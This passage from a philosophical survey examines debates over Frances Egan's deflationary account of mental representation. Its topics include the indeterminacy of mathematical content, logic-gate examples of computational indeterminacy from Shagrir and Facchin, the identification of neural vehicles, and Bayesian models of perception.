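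The argument from manipulation follows the philosopher Ian Hacking, who became convinced that electrons are real when he learned that physicists could spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge. Drayson points out that Nanay's examples are different, because the experimenters changed the size or position of an object and inferred that a state in the brain had changed too. Thomson and Piccinini have better examples. In one, researchers stimulated monkey neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys' eyes moved more often in that direction. But someone who denies that there are representations can take this result to show only that the neurons have certain effects.

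Drayson concludes that we should believe in neural representations only if our best theories need them. Egan is not one of her targets and could accept this conclusion about content. The conclusion also applies to vehicles, since it takes a theory to decide which neural events count as the same vehicle. Egan's realism about vehicles depends on theory in this way. She compares vehicles to genes, which biologists group by their effects while ignoring some of their chemistry.

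Ramsey sets a high standard for evidence of representations. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, reports that Ramsey and John Krakauer argue that many explanations work just as well if they replace representations with "causal mediators". Ramsey is a realist about what it would take to be a representation, but he doubts many particular cases. In the same issue, Kenneth Aizawa argues that scientists can instead justify representations by inferring unseen states from behavior, as they do elsewhere in the brain sciences.

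Drayson and Sprevak are also among the invited commentators for a symposium on Egan's book in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. Aizawa (2025), in *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, estimated that the symposium would be published in the last quarter of 2026.

### Realism on one side, eliminativism on the other

Neander points out that a realist can accept that scientists ascribe different contents to a state for different purposes, so long as one of the ascriptions is correct. Coelho Mollo agrees, and says that the pragmatist must therefore deny that there is any fact about content beyond the ascriptions. He also grants Ramsey's objection to cases like Twin Visua, that a mechanism may have a determinate content in the animal it evolved in even if a copy elsewhere would have another. To support pragmatism, a case would have to show content varying with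 explanatory interests within one kind of animal in one environment. Coelho Mollo treats the claim that content varies in this way as a largely empirical hypothesis. Egan's frog is the right kind of case to consider, because an ecologist takes its state to represent a fly, while a scientist studying its eyes takes the same state to represent a small dark moving thing. But a realist will say that at most one of these ascriptions is correct.

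It is harder to explain why pragmatists accept vehicles as real but not content, if cognitive science can't do without either. Coelho Mollo answered in 2017 that philosophers had made good progress in explaining computation in natural terms, but some forty years of work on content had achieved little. He added that pragmatism would lose most of its motivation if that work succeeded. On this answer, the case for pragmatism depends on how well that work is going, and his own assessment has since changed. In his comment on Chirimuuta's book, he reports wide agreement that causal relations and biological functions fix content, with most disagreement confined to the details. The details matter here, though, because Shea and Neander agree on that much but still assign different contents to the toad's cells.

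The opposite threat is that pragmatism becomes eliminativism. Coelho Mollo says that it would if a finished science could drop the gloss, but that this will never happen, because cognitive scientists set out to explain how animals deal successfully with things around them. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who think that basic forms of cognition involve no content, object in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that if talk of representations is only convenient labeling, the main reason for positing representations has gone. If the deflationists are right, some cognition has no content, as Hutto and Myin already claimed.

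Egan is closer to Hutto and Myin than to Fodor on content. Her theory of reaching doesn't mention content, though she offers the gloss as an alternative to their advice to give it up. Her theory also includes inner structures that carry out a subtraction, so Hutto and Myin can't claim her support against computation as they can against content. Someone who thinks reaching needs no inner computation would have to explain the movement in another way.

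### Whose purposes?

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander raises another objection, which applies to every view that ties content to purposes. She observes that an aim is itself a mental state with content. Aiming to explain how frogs see, for example, is different from aiming to explain how geese fly. If the frog's state gets its content from the scientist's aim, the pragmatist still has to explain where the aim gets its content. Neander thinks leaving this unexplained looks a lot like dualism, which treats the mind's ability to be about things as a basic feature of the universe.

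Coelho Mollo replies that the contents of beliefs and aims may need a different theory from the contents of states in the visual system. He suggests Dennett's, which would avoid both dualism and full realism. But Egan can no longer set beliefs aside, because she says in her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that attributing content to mental states is always pragmatically motivated, and her book applies this to everyday beliefs. So the scientist's aim has a determinate content only relative to somebody's purposes, and the same question arises about those purposes. Egan can say that an aim influences the scientist through its vehicle, whatever content anyone gives it. That would explain why the scientist writes "fly" and not "small dark moving thing", but it wouldn't explain what makes the word "fly" mean flies.

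Chirimuuta would stop the regress by leaving everyday thought as it is. Egan herself shows how much trouble philosophers have turning meaning into a causal relation. Chirimuuta takes this as a reason to keep meaning and causation separate, which also means that science has no authority to declare beliefs and reasons less real than causes.

Egan replies that her target is a philosophical mixture of the two, such as Fodor's claim that everyday talk of belief is an early form of cognitive science, in which believing something means being related to a sentence in the head. Egan thinks people use sentences to model one another's states. Suppose Ana believes that the cup is full and that full cups spill when tipped. Together these sentences imply that this cup will spill if she tips it, and that implication models a causal process in Ana that makes her carry the cup level.

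If this is how everyday psychology works, Chirimuuta cannot separate reasons from causes as cleanly as she would like. But a model can be accurate or inaccurate about what it models, and Ana's belief seems wrong if the cup is empty, even if no one is modeling her. Egan therefore needs a separate argument for her deflationary view of belief.

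## Whether mathematical content is a form of representation

On Egan's interpretation of their theory of reaching, Shadmehr and Wise claim that some brain states represent vectors, but not that any represent a cup. A critic can reply that if a pattern of firing really represents the vector (20, 15), some fact should make it represent that vector and no other, and Egan has argued that nobody has found such facts for cups or flies. If she means only that a theorist can pair the pattern with the vector, it is hard to see why she calls the vector a content. Orlandi doubts that it should be called one, because such a pairing gives little reason to treat the system as representing numbers. Facchin assumes that mathematical content is meant to be genuine content, and argues that it then fails the tests that Egan applies to other theories.

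### Why numbers need a natural basis

Egan argues that cognitive content doesn't need a natural basis because it belongs only to the gloss on the theory. Facchin points out that this argument doesn't cover mathematical content, which Egan places in the theory itself. If a foundation for the study of mind should not presuppose meaning, it should not presuppose that brain states mean numbers either.

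The usual theories of content do little to explain how a state could represent a number. A causal theory would require the number 53 to cause something, and numbers have no effects. A teleological theory would require a state whose natural function is to indicate 53, but 53 is never absent, so there is nothing for the state to indicate. Egan agreed in 2014 that both kinds of theory are "non-starters" here, and added that computational theories can succeed without any such relation. Structural similarity does better, because a row of brain states can have the same order as a row of numbers, although many other things have that order too.

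Matthen thinks Egan conceded too much. He assigns the values 1 and −1 to his retinal cell's responses to an edge on either side of its center, and 0 to its resting rate. He says natural selection could have favored such cells because they compute this function, and that an analysis of how excitation and inhibition add up explains how they compute it without mentioning meaning. The analysis does explain how the cell's firing comes to depend on the edge, so Matthen has found a natural basis for that pattern of dependence. But the numbers still come from whoever describes the pattern, because nothing in the cell makes 1, 0 and −1 a better choice than 3, 2 and 1.

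Facchin thinks Egan sometimes relies on an idea like Cummins's, that a state represents 53 if some interpretation pairs it with 53 and the device adds under that interpretation. The interpretation can exist even if nobody uses it, so this account is naturalistic enough. But Facchin suspects that it is circular, because Egan also seems to hold that a device computes a function by representing its arguments and values. Egan can reply that neither computing the function nor representing its arguments and values comes first. In 2014 she wrote that to describe a mechanism as computing a function "just is to construe its inputs and outputs as representing" the arguments and values, and in her reply to Kirchhoff she calls the representational description a "trivial consequence" of the computational one. This removes the circle, but it doesn't answer Facchin's main complaint, that a single device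 has too many interpretations.

### An adder for presidents

Facchin imagines a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9, so that its outputs run from 2 to 18. Its states can equally stand for the first eighteen presidents of the United States, in order of office. Under that interpretation, the device computes a function that takes Jackson, the seventh president, and Harrison, the ninth, to Lincoln, the sixteenth. The wiring and the grouping of voltages into types of vehicle are the same under both interpretations.

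Egan might object that the function on presidents is parasitic on addition, since nobody could state it without numbering the presidents and adding. But there are rivals within mathematics. Suppose we read each state as a power of two, so that the state for 7 stands for $2^7$, or 128. The device then multiplies:

| Interpretation | First input | Second input | Output | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
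| Numbers | 7 | 9 | 16 | Addition |
| Presidents | Jackson | Harrison | Lincoln | Addition by order of office |
| Powers of two | 128 | 512 | 65,536 | Multiplication |

The user of a slide rule adds two lengths, and the rule's logarithmic markings turn the sum into a product. Egan sorts devices by the function they compute, so an adder and a multiplier should be different kinds of device, but a slide rule is a single device that does both.

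Facchin also argues that the function a device computes can fail to determine its content. Suppose a gate has two signals, @ and #, and turns each into the other. If it is a logic gate, it computes negation whether @ means "true" or "false". If it need not be a logic gate, @ could stand for 2 and # for ½, and the gate would compute 1/*x*. Facchin argues that connecting a logic gate to others doesn't determine which signal means "true", because one can swap "true" and "false" throughout the larger device and still read it as computing some function.

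Facchin thinks no available kind of theory of computation can rule out all but one interpretation. Semantic theories hold that a system computes only if its states already have content, so they presuppose what Egan needs to explain. Mapping theories require only that physical states correspond to computational ones as the system changes, which is too easy to satisfy. One can map every state of a rock to the single state of a machine that never changes, and the rock then counts as computing the identity function. Mechanistic theories require a system to have the function of manipulating signals according to a rule. That excludes the rock, but the rule for the gate mentions only @ and #, so it doesn't determine which of them means "true". Finally, Facchin considers whether it could be a basic fact that @ means "true". Such a fact would make no difference to how the gate works, and an engineer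 could still use the gate with # meaning "true".

Facchin concludes that mathematical contents are indeterminate and so cannot be wrong, because a state can misrepresent only if it has a definite content. The inference from indeterminacy to the impossibility of error is weaker than the case for indeterminacy. Suppose that, given the inputs for 7 and 9, the device goes into the state for 15, producing 15 instead of 16, Buchanan instead of Lincoln, or 32,768 instead of 65,536. All three interpretations count this output as a mistake, and they would agree about any other output too. The candidate contents for the frog's state are more troublesome because they disagree about which snaps are mistakes. However, the three interpretations of the device agree only if we assume that it ought to follow the general pattern. Someone could also define a function that gives 15 for 7 and 9, and the device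 would then have made no mistake.

### What a measurement scale preserves

Egan answers Facchin in her 2025 book. Shagrir reports that she dismisses deviant interpretations as unexplanatory, because mathematical content is meant to characterize "the causal organization" behind an ability. She compares the relation between the mathematics and the mechanism to measurement. Orlandi describes the comparison using an object with a mass of seven grams. The object stands in no meaningful relation to the number 7, which Egan calls its "numerical representative". Scales of mass and temperature are not fictions, though, because these quantities share a structure with the numbers.

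The structure is easiest to see with mass. A balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and one can put two objects in the same pan. A scale assigns each object $a$ a number $\varphi(a)$ in such a way that

$$\varphi(a) \ge \varphi(b) \text{ exactly when } a \text{ is at least as heavy as } b,$$

$$\varphi(a \text{ and } b \text{ together}) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b).$$

A 7-gram stone and a 5-gram coin together balance a 12-gram weight. Changing from grams to ounces multiplies every number by the same constant, so the first two numbers still add up to the third. Rizza (2025) describes how Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes developed this approach in 1963 for psychological traits. They stated conditions under which a structure-preserving mapping into numbers exists, and the next task was to describe the transformations that convert one acceptable scale into another. Only what stays the same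 on every acceptable scale can be a fact about the thing measured, since anything that varies depends on the choice of scale.

Temperature shows the difference between facts about a scale and facts about what it measures. *On Temperature*, a short note on measurement, gives the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit as 9C = 5F − 160, and points out that the two scales differ in their numerals and not in the temperatures they report. Water at 10, 20 and 40°C is at 50, 68 and 104°F. The number 40 is twice 20, but 104 isn't twice 68, so the doubling comes from the Celsius scale. However, the rise from 20 to 40°C is twice the rise from 10 to 20°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees, so that comparison concerns the water.

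The condition for being an adder has the same form as the second condition for mass:

$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the input vehicles and $s_3$ is the output they cause. The interpretations in terms of numbers, presidents and powers of two are then like different scales for one device. Even the change from adding to multiplying has a counterpart in measurement. Physicists could measure mass on a scale where the numbers multiply when objects are put together, with 128 for seven grams and 512 for nine. They would have to rewrite their equations, but they would learn nothing new about mass.

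If the comparison holds, Facchin's demand for the one true content of a state is like asking whether water is really at 20 degrees Celsius or really at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. His rock also becomes less worrying, because mapping a rock's states to a machine that never changes no more credits the rock with a mind than giving its mass in grams does. But a kitchen scale whose pointer moves in proportion to the weight in its pan would also compute addition on Egan's definition. She can accept that, since she wants computation to explain abilities only together with an algorithm, a realization and facts about the environment, but she could not then say that computing a function is enough to distinguish brains from kitchen scales.

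### Whether the numbers are a second gloss

The comparison with measurement protects mathematical description, but it also implies that a state's mathematical content is not essential to it. Egan uses the comparison again for belief in a passage quoted in *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*, saying that different contents can pick out the same underlying state, much as 212 and 100 pick out the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. She thinks this fits her view that beliefs do not have their contents essentially. The same reasoning applies to vehicles. If 7, Jackson and 128 all pick out one state of the device, none of them is essential to that state.

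So the comparison is hard to reconcile with Egan's 2014 claim that computational states have their mathematical contents essentially, at least if the contents are particular numbers. She comes close to giving up that claim in her summary of the book, where she writes that the representational description has "a pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution". On this later view, theorists say "this state represents 7" for their own convenience, just as they say "this state represents an edge".

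The theory still attributes a structure to the device. Under every interpretation in the table, exchanging the two inputs leaves the output unchanged. A device that gave one output for Jackson and Harrison and another for Harrison and Jackson would not be an adder under any one-to-one relabeling that treated both inputs alike. An experimenter can test this without deciding what the states stand for. Calling the device an adder is a short way of attributing the whole pattern to it. By contrast, what Marr's structure does next does not depend on whether a theorist says it represents an edge or a discontinuity in the image.

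This suggests that the pattern of causes belongs to the theory proper and the particular numbers belong to a gloss, a division Egan could draw more sharply. She would also have to change her rule for sorting devices, so that two devices are of the same kind if their functions have the same structure, whatever the functions are defined on. The presidential adder would then be an ordinary adder, and so would the multiplier of powers of two, even though mathematicians treat addition and multiplication as different functions.

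Shagrir thinks a change like this would undermine Egan's approach. If computational theories don't distinguish between different functions that fit one device, he argues, mathematical content is "just a gloss". He is right about the content, but this does less damage to Egan's approach if the theory needs only the structure. Egan can answer the dilemma by accepting that mathematical content is only a mapping, and that the word "content" overstates what it is. She cannot then use mathematical content as an example of real representation inside the theory, as she did in 2014 when she argued against Chomsky that computational theories construe internal structures as representations of mathematical objects.

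### Infinite sums and noisy neurons

Kirchhoff objects to the structural claim itself. In *The Idealized Mind*, he argues that Egan mistakes features of a model for features of the brain, and in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* he finds three idealizations in Marr's edge filter. The filter's input is a continuous, noiseless distribution of light. Its convolution takes a weighted sum of the light around each point over an infinite domain, and no neuron can compute an infinite sum. Its derivatives are infinitely precise, though neurons fire irregularly. Kirchhoff concludes that nothing in the nervous system literally computes this function.

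He compares the filter to the ideal gas law, which assumes that molecules do not interact. Physicists use the law without believing that assumption, and he thinks vision scientists should treat the filter the same way. But physicists do believe that the pressure of a real gas roughly doubles when its absolute temperature doubles at constant volume. A vision scientist can likewise reject the infinite domain and still hold that a cell's output is close to the filter's. Little is lost, because the weights more than $5\sigma$ from the center make up only about 0.013 percent of the filter's total positive weight. Noise may matter much more, but experimenters can measure how far it moves a cell's output from the prediction.

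Egan says that such descriptions are approximately true and open to revision. She had earlier replied to a similar objection from Matthen, who thought neural networks "far too jittery" to compute a precise function. She wrote that any physical system, including a hand calculator, computes "only under idealization", and that a model is wrong if no neural structure can compute its function even under idealization. Evidence can therefore still count against her claims.

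Kirchhoff grants that a computational model may be approximately true. In the comments below his reply, he objects to the word "interpretable". He says that a system either computes addition or it doesn't, and that a system that adds only under an interpretation doesn't really add. Egan answers that to compute a function, a system needs only causes and effects that can be mapped to that function in the right way. "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world," she writes, and asks what extra "magical" ingredient Kirchhoff has in mind.

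She also presses him on laptops, which are physical and noisy too. His fullest answer, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, is that a computer cannot store an infinitely wide Gaussian or take an exact derivative, but it can approximate Marr's filter to any chosen precision. He therefore denies that his view rules out physical computers, and says only that we have no evidence that brains compute. This makes his position more plausible but weakens the argument from idealization. If a laptop can compute with finite precision, Kirchhoff needs another reason to think that a retina's finite precision prevents it from computing.

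Maley observes in *Comments on The Idealized Mind* that engineers stipulate which physical states of a computer correspond to which computational states and then build the machine to match, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the correspondence in the brain. Egan accepts that the evidence is better for computers, but denies that this makes computing a different thing in a brain.

Maley also worries that Kirchhoff's reasoning would extend to measurement. The standard equations for a nerve impulse treat voltage as changing continuously, although the current consists of separate ions. The equation for total current in a parallel circuit, which adds up the currents through the branches, is also an idealization. If the nerve equations predict 45 millivolts at a certain moment, is the membrane at exactly 45 millivolts, or at about 45, or does it have no voltage outside the model? Anyone who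 says it is at about 45 accepts the kind of approximate truth that Egan claims for the edge filter.

The exchange ends without agreement. In his last comment, Kirchhoff says that one can interpret a system in many ways, some correct and some not, so it must also be true that the system does compute the function in question. He doesn't say what would make this true. He adds that he doesn't much mind whether computers literally compute, and that he and Egan might agree that no physical computer computes the exact filter.

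His remark about correct and incorrect interpretations does point to a problem with settling for approximate truth, which is that more than one function can fit. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from one about 1.6 times narrower gives nearly the same shape as Marr's filter turned upside down, and a noisy cell's output could be equally close to either. Egan can accept that both descriptions are approximately true of the cell, because their predictions of its behavior differ very little.

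## Whether content is needed to fix which function is computed

Two filters of nearly the same shape make nearly the same predictions, so it hardly matters which of them a noisy cell computes. But a logic gate can fit two quite different functions exactly. If theorists can choose between those functions only by asking what the gate's states represent, then cognitive content affects the theory itself, because the theory specifies which function is computed. Egan holds that interests help to fix cognitive content. Shagrir points out that if cognitive content in turn helps to fix the function, the function also depends partly on interests, and the mathematical description becomes partly a gloss. Egan can't accept that, since she says computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

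### One gate, two functions

Shagrir's example is a gate, S, with two inputs and one output, each carrying either a high voltage (between 5 and 10 volts) or a low one (under 5 volts). The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. To describe S as a logic gate, somebody has to decide which voltage stands for "true".

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If low is true |
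|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The output of S is high when at least one input is high, so S computes OR if high represents true and AND if low represents true. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high represents true and OR if low represents true.

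Logicians call AND and OR dual functions, because exchanging "true" and "false" throughout the table for one gives the table for the other. A few functions, such as negation, are their own duals, and for them the exchange makes no difference. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, calculate how few. Of all the logical functions with $n$ inputs, the share that are their own duals is

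$$\frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^n}} = \frac{1}{2^{2^{n-1}}},$$

which is one in four for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. So if neurons are anything like logic gates, almost all of them will have this ambiguity.

Shagrir connects S in two ways to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In the first arrangement, a sensor sends a high voltage when pressed, and a high output from S moves the arm, so a touch on either side is enough to move it. In the second, a sensor sends a low voltage when pressed, and a low output moves the arm. A touch on the left alone gives S one low input and one high input, so the output is high and the arm stays still. The arm moves only when something presses on both sides.

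We naturally explain the first arm by saying that S computes OR, and the second by saying that it computes AND. Since S is the same gate in both arms, something outside S must determine which function is explanatory in each. Shagrir proposes that this is what the voltages represent. In the first arm, a high input represents pressure on one side, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. In the second, a low input represents pressure on one side, and a low output represents pressure on both sides.

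### Causes or contents

Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the facts outside S are causal. The arms behave differently because S receives different voltages, and how S responds to each voltage depends on its own causal organization. These facts may support a gloss about pressure, but she denies that the gloss explains the movement or determines what S computes. She says that specifying how S behaves under different voltages leaves "nothing indeterminate about S's computational description".

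That last claim doesn't follow. The first three columns of the table specify what S does with every pair of voltages, and both OR and AND fit them. Egan has shown that the physical behavior of S is determinate, which Shagrir never denied.

Her point about causes outside S is better. Pressure raises the voltage in one arrangement and lowers it in the other. Together with the table and the connection to the arm, this explains every movement either arm makes without saying that a voltage represents anything. It also explains the two names, since one arm moves when there is pressure on the left *or* the right, and the other when there is pressure on the left *and* the right.

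Even so, the first arm can also be described with AND, if we track stillness and the absence of pressure instead of movement and pressure. It stays still exactly when nothing presses on the left *and* nothing presses on the right. People prefer OR because they usually want to know when an arm moves. Shagrir says that the indeterminacy can extend to the entire system, but this also causes trouble for his solution. In the first arrangement, a low voltage represents the absence of pressure, so S combines two absences into a third, just as an AND gate would. To get OR, he has to add that the presence of pressure counts as true, which the content of the voltages doesn't settle.

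Egan could concede the point for a gate like this. OR and AND describe the same causal pattern with different labels, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do for temperature, so her theory would lose little by attributing only the pattern. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir agrees that a calculator would keep its computational identity if its 0 and 1 came to stand for apples and oranges. His main argument in the book uses a different gate, for which relabeling alone does not turn one description into the other.

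### A gate with three voltages

This gate, P, distinguishes low voltages (0 to 3 volts), medium ones (4 to 6) and high ones (7 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe P with only two values, we have to group medium with either low or high. If low and medium both count as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and P computes AND. If medium and high both count as 1, P computes OR. The higher voltages count as 1 in both descriptions, so the labels have not been swapped. In Egan's terms, the realization function has changed, and the gate has different vehicles.

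A second gate, Q, gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a medium output otherwise. If P and Q share their inputs and both inputs are high, P's output is high and Q's is medium. On the first grouping these outputs are 1 and 0, which is binary for two, so the device has added 1 and 1. On the second grouping they are 1 and 1, and the device is a pair of OR gates. No relabeling turns an adder into a pair of OR gates, so Egan can't say here that the two descriptions attribute the same structure.

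Shagrir argues that how a device's voltages are grouped depends on their content. If low and medium voltages stand for zero and high ones for one, the device adds, but it doesn't if medium voltages stand for the same thing as high ones. On this view, only sameness and difference of content matter. If the voltages stood for colors, replacing each color with a different fruit would not change the function.

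Egan's simplest answer would be that the device computes both functions. Shagrir accepts that it implements both, regardless of content, but he thinks that computing is more than implementing. He imagines two sensors that use the same function to do their job, although one of them also implements a second function. Engineers who discovered this would still treat the sensors as computationally equivalent. If the sensor with two functions were later moved to a job that used its second function, they would classify it by that function instead. So something must determine which function counts for which job.

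A device's task may determine only which of its functions is worth mentioning. A physicist can group a metal bar with a wooden one because they have the same temperature, but her interest in temperature doesn't give the bars their temperature. Shagrir considers this comparison and answers that a classification by temperature has to group the two bars together, whereas a computational classification may separate two devices that both implement an adder. He is right if "what a device computes" has to mean the one function that matters for its present task. But on Egan's definition of computing, the pair of gates computes both functions and so belongs to two kinds. She then has to admit that interests help select which function a theory names, but she already admits that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic.

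### What the device is for

Other philosophers want a single answer without appealing to content. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) classifies computational states by their functional properties, which an account of the mechanism can specify without semantic terms. For the gate with three voltages, this means looking at the effects of its outputs. If only a high output moves an arm, low and medium outputs have the same effect, and the gate computes AND. According to Shagrir, Piccinini thinks that in an animal it may be enough to look as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibers.

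Shagrir replies that medium outputs might turn out to move the arm a little. The gate would then compute AND or OR depending on whether a small movement counts as a movement, which the muscles can't determine.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, agree, and also appeal to the system's environment and selection history. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when neither receives light, swims upward when both receive bright light, and swims sideways in all other cases, so its circuit has the same pattern as P. If its ancestors did well because swimming upward in bright light took them to food near the surface, only upward swimming matters to that outcome, and the circuit has the function of computing AND. If they did well because swimming in any direction took them away from competitors, sideways swimming matters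 too, and the function is OR. If selection favored both, the circuit computes both. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf add that this history does not by itself give the circuit content, since hearts also have functions but represent nothing.

Shagrir uses an example to argue that function and content can conflict. Suppose that low outputs stand for apples and medium and high outputs for oranges, but that only high outputs move the arm. OR then explains how the device sorts fruit, and AND explains how it moves. He concludes that when scientists want to explain the sorting, content selects the function. But Egan can describe the sorting by saying that medium and high outputs occur when there is an orange and low ones when there is an apple. This correlation, which she puts in the ecological component, supports choosing OR just as well as the content does.

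Biological function would therefore give Egan a way to choose between functions without appealing to content, but defining computation by it would conflict with her own account. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept that if some of the plankton moved to new waters, where nothing in the animal used the circuit's output any more, the circuit would stop computing without changing physically. Egan holds that Marr's filter computes the same function in any surroundings, and her argument about Visua and Twin Visua depends on this. She would do better to put the history of selection in the ecological component, where it can explain why one of the functions a circuit computes is the one that helped the animal.

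### Leaving the interpretation out

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, would describe computations without using AND or OR. S and its mirror image respond differently to the same voltages, so an engineer with both gates in one machine could tell them apart without deciding which voltage means "true". Dewhurst thinks these responses are enough to identify the computation each gate performs. He agrees with Shagrir that a gate's logical function depends on content, but he thinks that function is separate from the computation the gate performs.

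Sorting devices this way separates many that people want to group together. An adder made of gates with three voltages counts as performing a different computation from one made of gates with two. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would also differ, as would two electrical gates working at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that, taken to the extreme, his argument might imply that no two machines ever perform the same computation. He suggests letting experts say which physical differences matter.

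Coelho Mollo's version avoids part of this difficulty. As Shagrir explains it, the table for P would list the letters A, B and C instead of voltages, and any device whose states fall into three classes that interact in the same way would fit it, whatever its material. A device with two stable states would still not be computationally equivalent to one with three, and Coelho Mollo thinks this is correct.

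A table that lists a device's responses as letters needs no content, so Egan could include it in her theory proper. But words like "adds" and "integrates" would then fall outside the computational theory, and she wants them in it because they group mechanisms that differ in detail. For example, models of the eye-position integrator whose neurons have switch-like compartments would have different tables from models without them, though all of them integrate. Shagrir similarly notes that scientists count both integration and Marr's edge detection as computational explanations, whatever the mechanism's finer structure. Egan therefore needs a coarser description than the full table, and more than one grouping may fit at a coarser level.

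Physiologists face a related choice in describing the LGMD, a locust neuron that tracks objects on a collision course with the animal and usually triggers an escape when its firing peaks. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out that the part of the cell where its signals merge can be described as adding them, or as multiplying quantities by adding their logarithms. The merging looks the same either way, so a physiologist has to find out what happens before and after it. If earlier stages take the logarithms of the signals and a later stage exponentiates the sum, the cell as a whole multiplies. Such evidence is causal, as Egan would expect, but it comes from outside the part whose function is in question.

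### Finding the vehicles

In a brain, researchers have to discover which physical states to group together. Mace and Roskies think that they must assign contents first, whereas Egan thinks that they need only correlations and that content is an aid to discovery. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe what some neural tissue does in purely causal language, but they object that a philosophy of science based only on that final result would ignore how scientists get there. Egan says that her account is consistent with their description of how researchers go back and forth between vehicle, content and function.

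The work on face patches contains a revision of this kind. Chang and Tsao had described a single code for each cell, but Shi and colleagues found that the code switches partway through the response. The candidate vehicle therefore changed from a cell's firing rate over a quarter of a second to its rate in one part of that period. Researchers would hardly have looked so closely if they hadn't thought these cells had something to do with faces, and to that extent Mace and Roskies are right. But the finding concerns which spikes go with which pictures, and one can state it without saying that any of the spikes represent a face.

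Memory is a harder case because researchers have not settled on a vehicle. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes the search for the engram, the change that learning leaves in the brain and recall later uses. Some neuroscientists look for it in molecules, others in synapses or groups of neurons. Experiments rarely separate these candidates, since an intervention on one usually alters the others. The limits of a group are also unclear, because adding a few neurons might give a better estimate of the same vehicle or pick out a different one.

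Assigning a content to a memory doesn't settle which physical structure carries it. If a mouse has learned that a certain cage is dangerous, the molecules, the synapses and the neurons are all candidates for carrying the memory. Most of the tests Mace lists are causal. The pattern should occur when the memory does, blocking it should impair the behavior, and recreating it should produce the behavior. In the comments below her piece, she agrees that the causal organization provides much of the explanation, and that her worries could be recast as worries about identifying causal structure "without too much loss". This supports Egan's view of content, but not Egan's confidence that the vehicles are real.

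In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace attacks that confidence. To show that a pattern is real, researchers have to find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools. Because connections differ from brain to brain, researchers can do this only by smoothing spike trains, averaging over animals or ignoring which cells were active. Mace thinks this is good practice but not evidence for realism, because the limits of the pattern come from conventions and instruments.

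Egan can reply that every vehicle is a coarse grouping of physical states. Six volts and nine volts both count as high in S, and the grouping is objective if whatever comes after the gate responds to both in the same way. A grouping of spike patterns would be objective in the same sense if the neurons that receive them responded alike to every pattern in the group. In the face patches, that depends on whether later areas treat early and late spikes differently. To test this for engrams, experimenters would first need a way to change the synapses without changing the molecules or the group of active neurons.

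## Bayesian theories of perception as a test case

A theorist can list everything a simple device like a logic gate does and then ask whether the list leaves anything out, but theories of perception seldom come with such a list. Many describe the visual system as weighing hypotheses about the size, shape or lighting of what is in front of it. Rescorla argues in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024) that nobody can state the theories without mentioning these properties. If he is right, cognitive content is part of some of the most successful theories in psychology, not just of a gloss on them.

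### From an image to an estimate

A round patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Both can send the same light to the eye, yet people see a bump. A Bayesian model explains this by treating vision as reasoning under uncertainty. It starts with hypotheses about the scene, which here are a bump or a hollow, with the light above or below. A *prior* gives each hypothesis a probability before the image arrives. Suppose that light from above has a probability of 0.8, and that bumps and hollows are equally probable. The *likelihood* is the probability of the image if a given hypothesis is true. For a patch with a bright top, it is 1 for a bump lit from above and for a hollow lit from below, and 0 for the other two combinations. Bayes' theorem turns these numbers into a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis $h$ given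 the image $e$:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}, \qquad P(\text{bump} \mid e) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Finally, the system settles on an estimate. It may always choose the most probable hypothesis, or it may choose at random in proportion to the posterior, in which case it will see a bump four times out of five.

The probabilities are degrees of confidence, or *credences*. They belong to a person's visual system, and the person knows nothing about them.

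Likelihoods contain assumptions about the world too. Bennett, Trommershäuser and van Dam, in *Bayesian Modeling of Perceiving*, begin with a system that estimates the slant of a surface from its texture and assumes that the marks on it are circles. If a mark's image is half as tall as it is wide, the surface should be slanted by about 60 degrees. Such a system could mistake an upright wall painted with ellipses for a slanted one.

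### Combining sight and touch

Size can take any value in a range, so a model of size perception uses curves instead of lists of probabilities. Suppose a block feels 10 centimeters tall and looks 14 centimeters tall. The errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, with a variance of 4 for touch and 1 for sight. If the prior is flat, favoring no height over another, the posterior peaks at an average in which each estimate counts in proportion to the reciprocal of its variance:

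$$\hat{s} = \frac{10/4 + 14/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 13.2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 0.8.$$

Sight gets 80 percent of the weight. The combined estimate has a lower variance than the estimate from sight alone, so adding touch helps even though touch is the less reliable sense.

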